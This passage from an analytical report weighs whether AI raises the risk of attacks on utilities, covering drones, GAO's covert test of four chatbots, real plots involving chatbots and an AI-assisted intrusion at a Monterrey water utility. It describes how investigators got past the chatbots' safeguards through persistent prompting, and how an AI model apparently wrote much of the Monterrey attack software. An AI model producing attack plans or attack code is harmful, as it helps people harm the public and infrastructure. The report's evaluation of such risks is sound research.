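None of the public cases is known to have involved a self-guiding drone. Philippi meant to steer his by hand. It is unclear from the reports on the Pennsylvania crash how the operator controlled the drone, and in the White House case there may have been no finished drone. These cases therefore provide no evidence that AI in flight has helped anyone attack the grid, but they also can't show that it wouldn't help, because nobody is known to have tried it.

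AI could also help before take-off by advising someone who plans to use a drone, which is why the US Government Accountability Office included a drone scenario in its test of four chatbots. The advice would leave no trace in the flight itself, so investigators would have to look for it in the suspect's chat records.

### Whether autonomy removes the need for a skilled pilot

People who worry about autonomous drones often argue that autonomy removes the need for a skilled pilot. This argument has some merit. The fast drones that racers and soldiers fly through video goggles take a lot of practice, and a beginner is likely to crash one. If software did the flying, people who could never have flown one themselves might try.

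But ordinary drones are already easy to fly, because manufacturers want to sell them to people with no training. Philippi expected to learn the controls of an unfamiliar drone on the day of the attack. Donohue cites a Justice Department audit that counted 83 attempts to deliver contraband to federal prisoners by drone between 2015 and 2020, with more each year. A smuggler who fails can try again another night, but these attempts still suggest that criminals had little trouble finding pilots well before today's AI.

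How much autonomy helps an attacker depends on how often the flying fails. Suppose an attacker has a one-in-eight chance of getting everything except the flying right. If the flying succeeds half the time, the attack succeeds about 6 per cent of the time, and perfect autonomy would double that to 12.5 per cent. If the flying already succeeds nine times in ten, perfect autonomy would only raise the attack's success rate from about 11 per cent to 12.5 per cent. The public cases seem closer to the second example, but there are too few to support a conclusion.

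Autonomy might matter more by letting one person do the work of several. A pilot normally steers one drone at a time, whereas software could fly many. The White House group had allegedly recruited far fewer people than it wanted, and a group that short of people might value anything that reduced the number it needed. In the public cases, though, the help that plotters lacked or got from others went well beyond flying. Philippi depended on other people for equipment, transport and lookouts, and software that steers a drone provides none of these.

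Software that flies the drone also has to be set up and tested, and a person who isn't steering may be unable to correct its mistakes. Some of the skill moves from the pilot to whoever prepares the drone. A chatbot might eventually help with that preparation, adding to the help the flight software gives, but no public case shows this.

### How far evidence from wars applies

In the war in Ukraine, both armies use small drones in enormous numbers, and cheap drones have destroyed equipment worth many times their price. In June 2025, Ukraine's security service damaged or destroyed bombers at several Russian air bases in a single operation. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation used 117 drones and took more than a year and a half to prepare.

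This operation proves that small drones, made with many of the same parts hobbyists buy, can do serious damage. That doesn't mean hobbyists could do the same, because the state intelligence service that planned it had explosives, trained pilots, information about the targets and money to replace whatever failed. The service is at least three rows above the low-resource attacker on RAND's scale.

Trained soldiers also miss often. Jakub Jajcay, who served in a drone unit in Ukraine, wrote in 2025 that about 43 per cent of his team's flights hit the intended target. An army can send another drone after a miss, but a lone attacker may get only one attempt before the police arrive, so a success rate that an army accepts could discourage an individual.

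Russia's campaign against Ukraine's power grid is even less like a small group's attack. Russia fires missiles and large factory-built drones, sometimes hundreds in one night, and hits the same facilities again after engineers repair them. These strikes have caused long and deadly blackouts. A single attack with homemade equipment can't put the same sustained pressure on repair crews.

Armed groups fall somewhere between states and small cells. Islamic State flew small armed drones during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017 without a state's backing, but it governed territory at the time and had workshops, an income and thousands of fighters. Its example shows that a non-state organisation can use armed drones, not that five people in a chat group could.

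Armies have developed self-guiding drones largely to cope with an enemy's electronic defences. Civilian attackers would seldom face such defences in peacetime, so the same software could help them much less than it helps soldiers.

The gap could narrow as soldiers take their skills home and as designs and software spread online. A veteran with a year's experience of flying armed drones would not count as low-resource, however little money they had. If AI could give a novice most of that veteran's knowledge, the evidence from wars would become more relevant. It would still be of little use for estimating how many people want to attack a utility, or whether they could get explosives without meeting an undercover agent.

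### Who may stop a drone over a utility

An American utility that finds a drone over a substation can call the police but generally may not bring the drone down. Federal law treats drones as aircraft, so destroying one can be a serious crime, even over a site where it isn't allowed. Interfering with its signals can also break communications law. These rules protect other aircraft, people on the ground, and the many operators whose drones stray over a site by accident.

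Until late 2025, only the federal departments of Defense, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security had clear legal power to stop drones. Each could use it only for particular sites and missions, such as military bases, nuclear facilities and major public events. An ordinary substation was usually not covered unless it was part of a federal investigation. The powers of Justice and Homeland Security were temporary, and they lapsed for about six weeks during the government shutdown that began in October 2025.

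In December 2025, Congress passed the SAFER SKIES Act as part of the annual defence bill. The act extended the two departments' powers until 2031 and let state and local police stop drones that pose a credible threat, provided that the officers have completed federal training and use approved equipment. Utilities did not gain the same power, so they still depend on a trained officer being close enough to act. A rural county with a remote substation may not have such an officer.

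The other change would restrict where drones may fly. In 2016 Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to create a process for certain facilities to request restrictions on drones overhead. The FAA missed its deadlines for years, and in June 2025 President Trump ordered it to move ahead. By August 2026 it had proposed a rule, known as Section 2209 after the part of the law that requires it. The main benefit of such restrictions would be to make suspicious drones easier to identify, because if law-abiding pilots stay away, staff and police have more reason to respond quickly to a drone that doesn't. The restrictions would not physically stop anyone, and a terrorist would ignore them.

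Swisher (2026), in *Drones are the next big security challenge for critical infrastructure*, argued that the features that make drones useful to utilities also make them useful to attackers. That is true of many tools, and it does not establish how often attackers use drones. Swisher is chief revenue officer of SkySafe, which sells information about drone activity and stands to gain if utilities decide that they need to monitor their airspace, though she may still be right that some of them should.

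Counter-drone powers made no visible difference in the Pennsylvania, Nashville or White House cases. The Pennsylvania drone crashed, and no one reported an attempt to stop it. In the other two cases, the FBI arrested people before they launched anything. This is a reason for a utility with a limited budget to prioritize good police contacts and quick repairs over expensive equipment, at least while drone attacks remain so much rarer than attacks on foot.

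## The US Government Accountability Office's test of four chatbots

None of the attackers and plotters described so far is reported to have asked a chatbot for help. In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, posed as would-be attackers and asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan attacks. In under 12 hours, each chatbot had produced a plan that GAO considered workable. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 18 November, is good evidence that the chatbots' safeguards could fail, but much weaker evidence that the chatbots would make an attacker more dangerous.

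### How the investigators ran the test

Maggie Hassan, a Democratic senator from New Hampshire, asked GAO to describe how people could use commercial AI to threaten national security and harm the economy. After talking to experts, GAO chose two scenarios: a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It picked the four most used chatbots as of April 2026 and randomly assigned two to each scenario. The companies behind the chatbots did not know about the test. GAO has not revealed which chatbot produced which plan.

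GAO's table lists a drone for only one of those two plans, although FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) describes both as drone attacks. The chatbot suggested the drone, which was not part of the scenario. Nobody flew a drone in the test, so it provides no evidence on whether autonomous flight would help an attacker.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary on the report, gives more detail on the method. The investigators used made-up identities of ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They began with free accounts and later paid for consumer subscriptions to three of the four services, so the AI cost them little. They were to stop testing a chatbot when it gave them potentially feasible information or after 24 working hours, whichever came first. Every chatbot's safeguards reacted at some point, and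 the investigators got past them each time.

Because of the stopping rule, "under 12 hours" is the time the investigators took to get something that looked feasible. They found out only later how much of it was right.

### How GAO checked the plans

GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. According to Brinsa, the experts included a bomb squad commander and a director responsible for keeping operations running in an emergency at an association of electric companies. Investigators also visited suggested locations and looked for the suggested materials. They did not build a device or attack anything, and they left some steps unchecked because of safety concerns and limited time.

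GAO called a plan "viable" if a person "would likely be able to carry out the actions", according to *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks* (Lichtenberg, 2026). This definition covers what the attacker can do but not how the attack affects the grid. The attackers at the Metcalf substation, for example, carried out their attack but caused no large outage.

Kevin Walsh, GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity, said the experts had confirmed that the grid attack would have an impact, according to FedScoop. That could mean anything from a repair bill to a blackout lasting days. GAO's summary does not state how many customers would lose power, for how long, or at what cost, and it does not mention any simulation of how the grid would respond. The test is therefore of almost no use for estimating the damage factor in the formula for expected harm.

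GAO's conclusion is much stronger than this evidence supports. GAO says that if the investigators had been malicious and had carried out the plans, they could have caused "grave harm to the security and economy of the country". That is easy to believe of a bomb in a crowd, but for the grid, the best check is what real attackers have done. The Moore County attack did grave harm to one county but had no noticeable effect on the national economy. A plan might do far more damage than that, but GAO's summary gives no reason to think that these two would.

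Some details in the plans were wrong. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that one plan put roads in the wrong places, and that in another case investigators noted a physical obstacle at the site. Such mistakes are visible to anyone who visits, so they may not matter much. Technical mistakes are harder for a novice to notice, and their number is unknown because GAO did not check every step.

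### What four successes out of four show

Walsh said the testing was not "a statistically significant sample", according to Lichtenberg. GAO tried each chatbot once, on one scenario, and all four attempts succeeded. If attempts like these worked half the time, four in a row would succeed only one time in sixteen. So the safeguards of popular chatbots probably failed more often than not against testers like GAO's in spring 2026. The evidence on the grid alone is weaker, since two successes in a row would happen one time in four at the same odds.

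Covert tests are well suited to finding this sort of weakness. GAO's *Investigative Operations* (2007), testimony to a House committee, describes the agency's covert tests as a way to identify vulnerabilities at federal agencies. One success proves that someone can get past a safeguard, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary person would succeed or how much it would help them.

GAO's testers used false identities to look like ordinary people, but they had investigators' training. They could probably tell a useful answer from a useless one better than most novices could, and they had colleagues to ask and no reason to fear arrest. GAO acknowledges that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

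The investigators were also persistent. According to FedScoop, one company discussed more than 300 of the investigators' prompts with GAO. If they sent all of these within the 12 hours, they averaged more than one every two and a half minutes. Many people would give up sooner, though someone determined to attack the grid might not.

GAO randomly assigned scenarios to chatbots, rather than randomly assigning people to work with or without AI, as a controlled trial of uplift would. Its published findings describe only people working with AI, which is one of the three conditions that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. Without a group limited to ordinary tools, or a run in which the AI worked alone, nobody can separate what the chatbots contributed from what the investigators knew or could have found online.

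GAO could have added a small comparison group without much difficulty. Two more teams of investigators could have worked on the grid scenario for up to 24 hours using websites and manuals, and the same experts could have judged all the plans without knowing which team wrote each one. Four plans would still be a tiny sample, but if the teams without AI had also finished within a day or two, GAO would have had to drop its main claim about what the chatbots added.

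### Hours instead of weeks or months

That claim is about the time the chatbots saved. On the web page for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the agency says that the information "wasn't new" but that the chatbots turned it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". By GAO's account, the chatbots collected and organised information that a person could have found elsewhere.

GAO timed four tests with AI, but its published findings do not describe anyone doing the same work without it. "Weeks or months" may be an estimate by the experts or the investigators, and possibly a sensible one. But someone who disarms bombs or keeps power companies running does not necessarily know how long a novice would take to plan an attack.

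The two sides may also use different units. The stopping rule was in working hours, so the 12 hours probably are too, while people usually count weeks and months on a calendar. The size of the gain depends heavily on how many hours a person would work in those weeks. The figures below are illustrations, with a full-time week of 40 hours:

| How the person works without AI | Hours of work | Speed-up if the chatbot takes 12 hours |
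|---|---|---|
| One hour an evening for three weeks | 21 | 1.75 times |
| Full-time for three weeks | 120 | 10 times |
| Full-time for three months | About 520 | About 43 times |

All three rows fit the phrase "weeks or months", but the largest speed-up is about 25 times the smallest. The chatbot saves nine hours in the first row, which is convenient but unlikely to make a harmless person dangerous.

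GAO also stopped timing before the checking began, and the checking took experts and site visits. Someone who spends weeks on research uses part of that time to compare sources and discard errors. An attacker with a 12-hour plan would have to do some of this checking too, or risk acting on a wrong plan. A fair comparison would time both people until they had a plan they were prepared to act on.

Real attacks also suggest that "months" is too long for simple ones. Rosenthal's group damaged a power station about once every three weeks in late 2022, with no known help from a chatbot. The plans in GAO's test may have been more ambitious and could therefore have taken a person longer to prepare.

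### Whether saved time adds to the risk

Even if GAO is right that a chatbot saves an attacker weeks, the saving counts as uplift only if it leads to more attempts, more successes or more damage.

Faster research may change little for someone who is already determined to attack. Skyler Philippi, the man behind the Nashville plot, needed equipment, transport and people he thought he could trust, none of which a chatbot can supply. If preparations take 20 weeks and research is three of them, cutting the research to 12 hours shortens the preparations by about 14 per cent but doesn't change the attack itself. The time saved would matter more to someone like Rosenthal, who attacked repeatedly, because he could fit more attacks into a year.

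Saving time could matter most for people who have not decided whether to attack. Weeks of research give an angry person time to calm down, get bored or confide in a friend who calls the police. A plan that takes a weekend removes much of that delay. If 1,000 people a year seriously thought about attacking the grid and 2 per cent of them went on to try, there would be 20 attempts. If quick plans raised the share to 3 per cent, there would be 30, an increase of half. GAO's test could not have detected this effect, because its investigators were doing a job and were not tempted to drop the idea.

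But the ten extra attackers would probably be less capable than the first twenty. A person who would have given up during three weeks of reading may also give up when it is time to spend money or drive to the site. They would also have learned less, and might not know what to do when part of the plan turned out to be wrong. If all ten failed, they would add nothing to the marginal risk.

GAO's comparison of 12 hours with "weeks or months" assumes that the person would eventually produce a plan without AI. A more worrying possibility is that some people never would. GAO says elsewhere in the report that AI helps less-skilled people by "filling knowledge gaps", and public information can be out of reach for someone who doesn't know what to look for or can't understand what they find.

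If many would-be attackers are in this position, the chatbots add much more than speed. To find out, researchers would have to give real novices the task without AI and count how many fail, as they have done in controlled trials on other subjects. The burglars in Washington and Oregon managed without such help, but more ambitious attacks may require it.

### What the companies answered

All four companies said they had improved their products since the test. According to Lichtenberg, OpenAI replied that GAO had used an out-of-date version of ChatGPT, and Google said that the test did not involve its latest models. Mascaro reports that SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each new model.

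The objection that GAO tested older models is fair. GAO ran its test in the spring and published in the autumn, and companies update their chatbots far more often than that, so many people no longer use the versions tested. The companies say the new versions have improved, but no one has published a repeat of the test that could confirm it. Newer models are also generally more capable, so when their safeguards fail, their advice may be more useful to an attacker. The age of the models is a good reason to test again, and would be equally so if the chatbots had passed.

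OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found that three fell short of its current policy, according to Brinsa. The company that discussed more than 300 prompts with GAO, which may also have been OpenAI, said that a third of the results were harmless answers, a third were refusals, and in the rest the chatbot steered the user towards something less harmful. FedScoop reports that Walsh told an interviewer this was "almost showing off their safeguards", but that GAO had got the information it wanted.

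Both counts can be right because OpenAI graded each answer separately, while GAO judged what its investigators had at the end. If a chatbot gives a bad answer one time in a hundred, someone who receives 325 answers has about a 96 per cent chance of getting at least one. Most users who persist can therefore get something they shouldn't, even when the failure rate is low. The harm depends on what the bad answers contain, which outsiders can't judge because GAO has withheld them. GAO was right to withhold them, but the public now has to rely on either GAO's account or OpenAI's.

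Anthropic, which makes Claude, conceded the most. It did not dispute that "a determined tester can get harmful content" from an AI system, and said it took the finding seriously, though it could not verify it. It also said it uses several layers of safeguards because any single one can fail. This approach is sensible, but in GAO's test the safeguards did not stop any of the four chatbots before it produced a plan. Brinsa reports that one company suspended the investigators' account after the testing ended. That might have interrupted a real attacker who still needed advice, but the investigators already had their plan.

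Anthropic also objected to the comparison between the models. Its objection is strong, because a chatbot that GAO tested once on a bombing can't be ranked against one that it tested once on an attack on the grid. GAO did not publish a ranking, and it prevented anyone else from making one by withholding which results belonged to which company. As a result, customers and regulators can't tell whether some of the four chatbots were much harder to misuse than others.

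### Senator Hassan's conclusion and the planned hearings

Hassan said that a terrorist could now get "a concrete playbook" for a deadly attack from an AI platform in less than 12 hours. This is close to what GAO found, although it took trained investigators to get the plans and some details were wrong. She added that if Congress does not act, it is "a question of when — not if" someone will use AI to plan and carry out a major attack.

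That prediction will probably come true whatever the test found. As chatbots become as common as search engines, someone who carries out a major attack will eventually have used one, just as nearly all attackers will have used a phone. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) notes that, according to the authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada have already used chatbots. Congress needs to know how many attacks would not have happened, or would have done less harm, without the chatbot. GAO did not try to estimate this. Walsh concludes that misuse of the technology is "a growing risk to our nation", but a single round of tests can't show that the risk is growing.

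Hassan will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027 and has promised that one of its first hearings will be about AI risks. GAO made no recommendations, so the senators will have few proposals to start from. They could ask the agency to repeat the test on current models and add a group without AI. That would show whether the companies' improvements work and provide evidence to test the claim about weeks and months.

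In March 2026 August Pfluger, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee of the House Homeland Security Committee, requested a separate, broader GAO review of terrorism that uses AI. In his letter, quoted in the committee's *Subcommittee Chairman Pfluger Requests GAO Review of Threats Posed by AI-Enabled Terrorism* (2026), he called the challenges of countering such threats "not well understood". In November 2025 the House had passed his bill requiring the Department of Homeland Security to assess each year how terrorist organisations use generative AI. Unlike a one-off test, a yearly assessment could detect a rise in attempts. But the bill is about organisations, and the people who have cut power in the United States were mostly burglars or remain unidentified.

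## Plots in which the attacker used a chatbot

GAO's investigators only pretended to plan attacks. Since the beginning of 2025, police in Europe and North America have found chatbot records of people who meant to carry out real ones. Some of those people injured others. The best-documented cases show that the attacker used AI, but not that AI made the attack possible or worse.

### The dozen plots in the ICCT study

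On 28 October 2026, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a European research organisation, published *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* by Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova. They looked for plots in Europe and North America since early 2025 in which someone used generative AI to prepare violence, and set aside the much more common use of AI to make propaganda. They identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots and analysed twelve violent ones.

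The most recent case described is from Montreal, where police arrested a teenager in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police allege that the teenager used AI in "the potential planning of an attack" but have released few details.

Renard and his co-authors write that AI is "quickly becoming a key feature in terrorist activities" and that chatbots "supported" the twelve plots. Their collection can show that plotters use chatbots and what for, but it includes only plots that involved AI, so it can't show whether those plots went further or did more harm than plots without AI.

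A month earlier, Renard and Vlagyimirova had helped write *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how European security services see terrorism. It analysed 41 official reports from 23 EU countries and found the threat "persistent rather than fundamentally transformed". Both findings can be true, because plotters could take up a new tool without becoming more numerous or more dangerous. But most of the official reports came out in 2025, so they could have missed a change that began that year.

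ICCT's twelve plots are few compared with the total number of terrorist attacks. Europol's *EU TE-SAT 2026* (2026), the EU police agency's annual report on terrorism, counted 45 attacks in the EU in 2025, most of them by lone actors or small groups. Even if all twelve plots were among those 45, they would make up only 27 per cent. The share of attacks with known AI use is probably lower, since ICCT also covered North America and most of 2026.

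### Las Vegas

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old US Army Special Forces soldier, fatally shot himself in a rented vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel just before it exploded. The explosion injured seven bystanders, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Metro to release more details on Cybertruck explosion*. Five days earlier he had asked ChatGPT several questions about explosives. He had no criminal history, and neither the local police nor the FBI had been watching him. The FBI said the bombing was probably a suicide.

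The local sheriff, Kevin McMahill, called Livelsberger's use of AI a "game changer", according to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*. McMahill knew of no earlier case in the United States of someone using ChatGPT to help build a device. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given Livelsberger information that was already public and had warned him against harmful or illegal activities. Experts interviewed for the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) disagreed about whether ChatGPT's role in the attack was concerning.

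McMahill spoke within a week of the explosion, when investigators had not yet recovered data from a laptop, a phone and a smartwatch that might have shown what Livelsberger had learned from other sources. Livelsberger may well have been the first to use ChatGPT in this way, but that doesn't mean he needed it. OpenAI had an interest in playing down ChatGPT's role.

Livelsberger acted alone, but he was a Special Forces soldier with specialist training, so he wasn't a low-resource attacker. His case provides little evidence about what a chatbot can do for an untrained person.

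### Palm Springs

Guy Edward Bartkus, a 25-year-old Californian, fits the definition better. On 17 May 2025 he set off a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, killing himself and destroying the building. Four bystanders were hospitalized and later released, according to Long Beach Post's *Washington man allegedly motivated by anti-life ideology*. He believed that people should not be born without their consent.

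Records from an AI chat application show that Bartkus researched explosives in January, nearly four months before the attack, according to the US Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*. The department did not claim that this research made a difference. Its case was against Daniel Park, who shared Bartkus's beliefs. Prosecutors alleged that Park sent Bartkus large quantities of chemicals, stayed with him for two weeks while they were "running experiments" in a garage, and paid for another shipment days before the bombing.

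It is also unclear whether Bartkus used what the chatbot told him to make the bomb. OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* (2025) reports that, according to the criminal complaint, investigators could not "conclusively" establish that the bomb contained the main material he had researched. He may instead have relied on Park, his own experiments or something he read elsewhere.

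Park faced up to 15 years in prison for providing material support to terrorists. He died in custody on 24 June 2025, according to Cliffipedia's *2025 Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing*, so no court will examine how much each kind of help mattered. If the allegations are true, Park supplied materials, money and companionship. Skyler Philippi, the man behind the Nashville plot, depended on other people for much the same things.

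### Other kinds of help

Some attackers have used AI for things other than technical research. In May 2025 a 16-year-old boy stabbed three fellow pupils at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. He had used generative AI to prepare for the attack and to draft his manifesto, according to GNET. Better writing in a manifesto may bring an attacker more attention, but it doesn't make the attack more likely to succeed.

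A chatbot could also encourage someone to attack. Jaswant Singh Chail discussed his plan to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II with a chatbot he treated as his girlfriend. He was armed when police arrested him at Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021, and a court later convicted him of treason. Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism law for the British government, made AI the theme of his 2025 annual report (Allen, 2025, *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?*). Such encouragement would raise the number of attempts even if the chatbot could provide no information about weapons. Its effect is hard to prove, because someone who confides in a chatbot may already have decided to attack.

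Organised groups use chatbots too. Tech Against Terrorism, which tracks extremists online, found that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT for research before a deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025 (McElroy, 2026, *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*). According to ICCT, militants from the Nigerian group Boko Haram told a Cambridge University researcher that they "use it a lot". The Cambridge report found a possible benefit only in planning attacks and solving technical problems, and acknowledged the limits of its research (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Boko Haram has experienced fighters who can test an answer and discard it if it is wrong, which a lone beginner often can't do.

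| Case | Target | Reported use of AI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsor, December 2021 | Queen Elizabeth II | Discussed the plan with a companion chatbot | Arrest; conviction for treason |
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Hotel | Research on explosives | Attacker dead, seven people injured |
| Palm Springs, May 2025 | Fertility clinic | Research on explosives | Attacker dead, four people in hospital; alleged accomplice died in custody |
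| Pirkkala, May 2025 | School | Manifesto and preparation | Three people stabbed |
| New Delhi, November 2025 | Red Fort, a historic site | Research on explosives | Deadly explosion |
| Montreal, August 2026 | School (alleged) | Possible planning (alleged) | Teenager arrested |

### No power or water targets

None of these six attackers or groups is known to have targeted a power grid or water utility. They chose people and places that would draw attention or that they had a grievance against. This is weak evidence that people who use a chatbot to help with violence mostly want to hurt people rather than disrupt utilities.

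The absence of infrastructure targets among these six plots is not evidence that chatbots would be useless against infrastructure. Even if one in ten chatbot-assisted plots were aimed at power or water, a random sample of six would contain no such plot slightly more than half the time. These six are also not a random sample, because police or researchers chose which cases to publicise.

Collections of terrorist plots would also miss many attacks on the grid. Greenwood, Crahan and Rosenthal cut power to commit burglaries, so they would not appear in a study of terrorists and extremists even if they had used a chatbot. The Berlin arson attacks could appear in such a study if a trial revealed that the arsonists had used one. That would be the first clear case of attackers using a chatbot to plan a physical attack on a grid.

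### Faster research or new abilities

Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, argue that people often overstate the danger. They found from case studies that AI has made terrorists more efficient rather than given them new abilities. Terrorists have usually preferred methods that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt, such as knives and vehicles. President Obama warned in 2009 that terrorists might use computers as weapons of "mass disruption", but Glazzard and his co-authors know of no destructive cyberattack since then that anyone can confidently attribute to a terrorist organisation.

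They also point out that a tool may only seem useful. A plotter could trust a chatbot's wrong answer and fail because of it. The case would still be recorded in a dataset as AI-assisted, even though AI made the attack less likely to succeed.

Glazzard and his co-authors' argument is persuasive about terrorism as a whole, where someone has usually tried each method before. It is less persuasive about a single beginner, who may gain a new ability from information that bomb squads already have. They accept that AI could lower some barriers to entry. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, likewise expects AI to make planning easier without quickly transforming terrorism.

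There is little research on this point. Glazzard and his co-authors cite a review of 28 studies on AI and terrorism, only one of which discussed how better access to information helps terrorists, and only in passing. Experts also disagree about how much jihadists use AI. In an unpublished paper that Glazzard and his co-authors cite, the political scientist Thomas Hegghammer observed that jihadists appeared not to be using generative AI because they had no operational need for it. The Boko Haram interviews suggest that at least some fighters in Nigeria do use it, though the same may not be true of a lone sympathiser in Europe.

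### What plot records leave out

Police usually find chat records by searching a suspect's devices and accounts. Livelsberger and Bartkus both died in their attacks, so investigators could identify them and search their homes. Nobody has identified the people who attacked the Moore County substations, so investigators have no chat records to read. Known cases of AI use are therefore mostly ones in which the attacker was caught, died or left obvious traces. If AI helped other attackers escape, their attacks would be missing from these cases.

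The record also leaves out anyone who dropped the idea after a chatbot gave the kind of warning that Livelsberger ignored. The missing cases could therefore include both harm that AI caused and harm that it prevented, and nobody knows which is larger.

Even a complete record would not show that the attackers needed AI. If half of all would-be attackers routinely looked things up with a chatbot, about half of all plots would involve one even if it made no difference to any of them. Small Wars Journal cites an article by Broekaert and Webber titled "AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025", but a surge is to be expected when the whole population is using chatbots more. The figure may be higher still because many suspects are young. Cook (2026) reports in *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11* that about a third of the terrorism suspects arrested in the EU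 in 2025 were under 18.

Researchers could get closer to an answer by checking every plot for AI use, including those where nobody has mentioned it, and comparing the results of plots with and without it. Cook reports that about half of the 45 EU attacks in 2025 failed or were foiled, which gives a rough benchmark. But a dozen cases is too few to show whether AI helped, because if it made no difference and each plot had an even chance of success, there would be about a one in fourteen chance that nine or more of the twelve succeeded. The comparison would also be misleading if more careful plotters were more likely to use AI.

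### When chat records lead police to a suspect

Using a chatbot can also make an attacker easier to catch. In March 2026 a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI detected and reviewed the conversations and reported him to the FBI, which alerted local police. He pleaded guilty after his arrest and received eight years of probation and two years of electronic monitoring, according to the Korean news site iNews24 (2026). His lawyer said he had not owned the guns he boasted about.

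OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026) says that reporting a man's plan to kill his ex-girlfriend "plausibly prevented harm". That seems fair, but he had also been calling and texting her repeatedly, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*, so she might have gone to the police herself. In Brazil, an alert from OpenAI led to the arrest of a man who had discussed harming his eight-year-old son and himself, according to OECD's *ChatGPT Alerts Authorities to Suspected Child Harm Plot in Brazil* (2026). Neither case involved terrorism or infrastructure.

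A provider can also notice a warning sign without reporting it. In June 2025 OpenAI banned the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old Canadian, after its systems flagged possible misuse related to violence. About a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, but managers decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI's policy allowed reviewers to contact the police if there was an immediate risk of serious physical harm. Eight months after the ban, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and injured about 25, according to the police account in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

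OpenAI's leaders apologised for not telling the authorities. Dominican Republic Post's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), a republished Al Jazeera article, reports that the government of British Columbia sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September 2026, and that victims' families have also filed suits. Courts have yet to decide whether OpenAI is liable. It is unclear what the police would have done with a report in June 2025, months before the attack.

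Reporting more people would bring more false alarms. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a user to the San Francisco police over alleged threats to its chief executive. The man said he had been joking, and the police neither detained nor charged him. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told Al Jazeera that current models can't reliably tell a hypothetical conversation from one likely to lead to harm. Jenin Younes, a civil liberties lawyer, thought forcing companies to monitor their users would probably go too far, though she took the danger of mass-casualty attacks seriously.

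Would-be attackers are so rare that even an accurate detection system would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack, and its system flags 90 of those 100 along with one in 10,000 of the other users. It would flag about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in 100 of those flagged would be planning an attack. Human reviewers can dismiss many of the false alarms, but they can also decide not to report someone who later kills, as happened in the Tumbler Ridge case.

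AI could still reduce the overall risk if chatbot providers report attackers to the police. Suppose chatbot advice raised an attacker's chance of success from 20 to 25 per cent, but these reports led police to stop one in five of the attackers who used it. The overall chance of success would fall back to 20 per cent. If police stopped more than one in five, attackers would succeed less often with chatbots than without them.

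## The AI-assisted intrusion at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico

In January 2026 an unidentified attacker got into the office network of the utility that provides water and drainage in Monterrey, Mexico, then tried and failed to reach its operational technology. An AI model carried out much of the technical work. There is no record that the attacker ever controlled any water equipment. Unlike this attacker, none of the plotters known to have used a chatbot went after a power or water utility.

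### The campaign and the evidence

The utility was one victim of a wider campaign between December 2025 and February 2026. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, counted nine Mexican government bodies among the victims. In *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* ("OT" means operational technology), the security company Dragos counted 11 government bodies plus the utility. Gambit said the attacker stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026).

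Some of the alleged victims dispute that they were breached. According to The Star's *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude to steal Mexican data trove* (2026), the federal tax authority checked its access logs and found no evidence of a breach, the electoral institute said it had not identified one, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had broken into its systems. The water utility did not immediately comment when reporters asked in February.

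Gambit's researchers found the attacker's records, including long conversations with Claude, while testing new ways to observe hackers online. Gambit then asked Dragos, an industrial security firm, to assess what had happened at the utility. Dragos examined more than 350 files, mostly attack software that AI had written, and published its report on 6 May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*.

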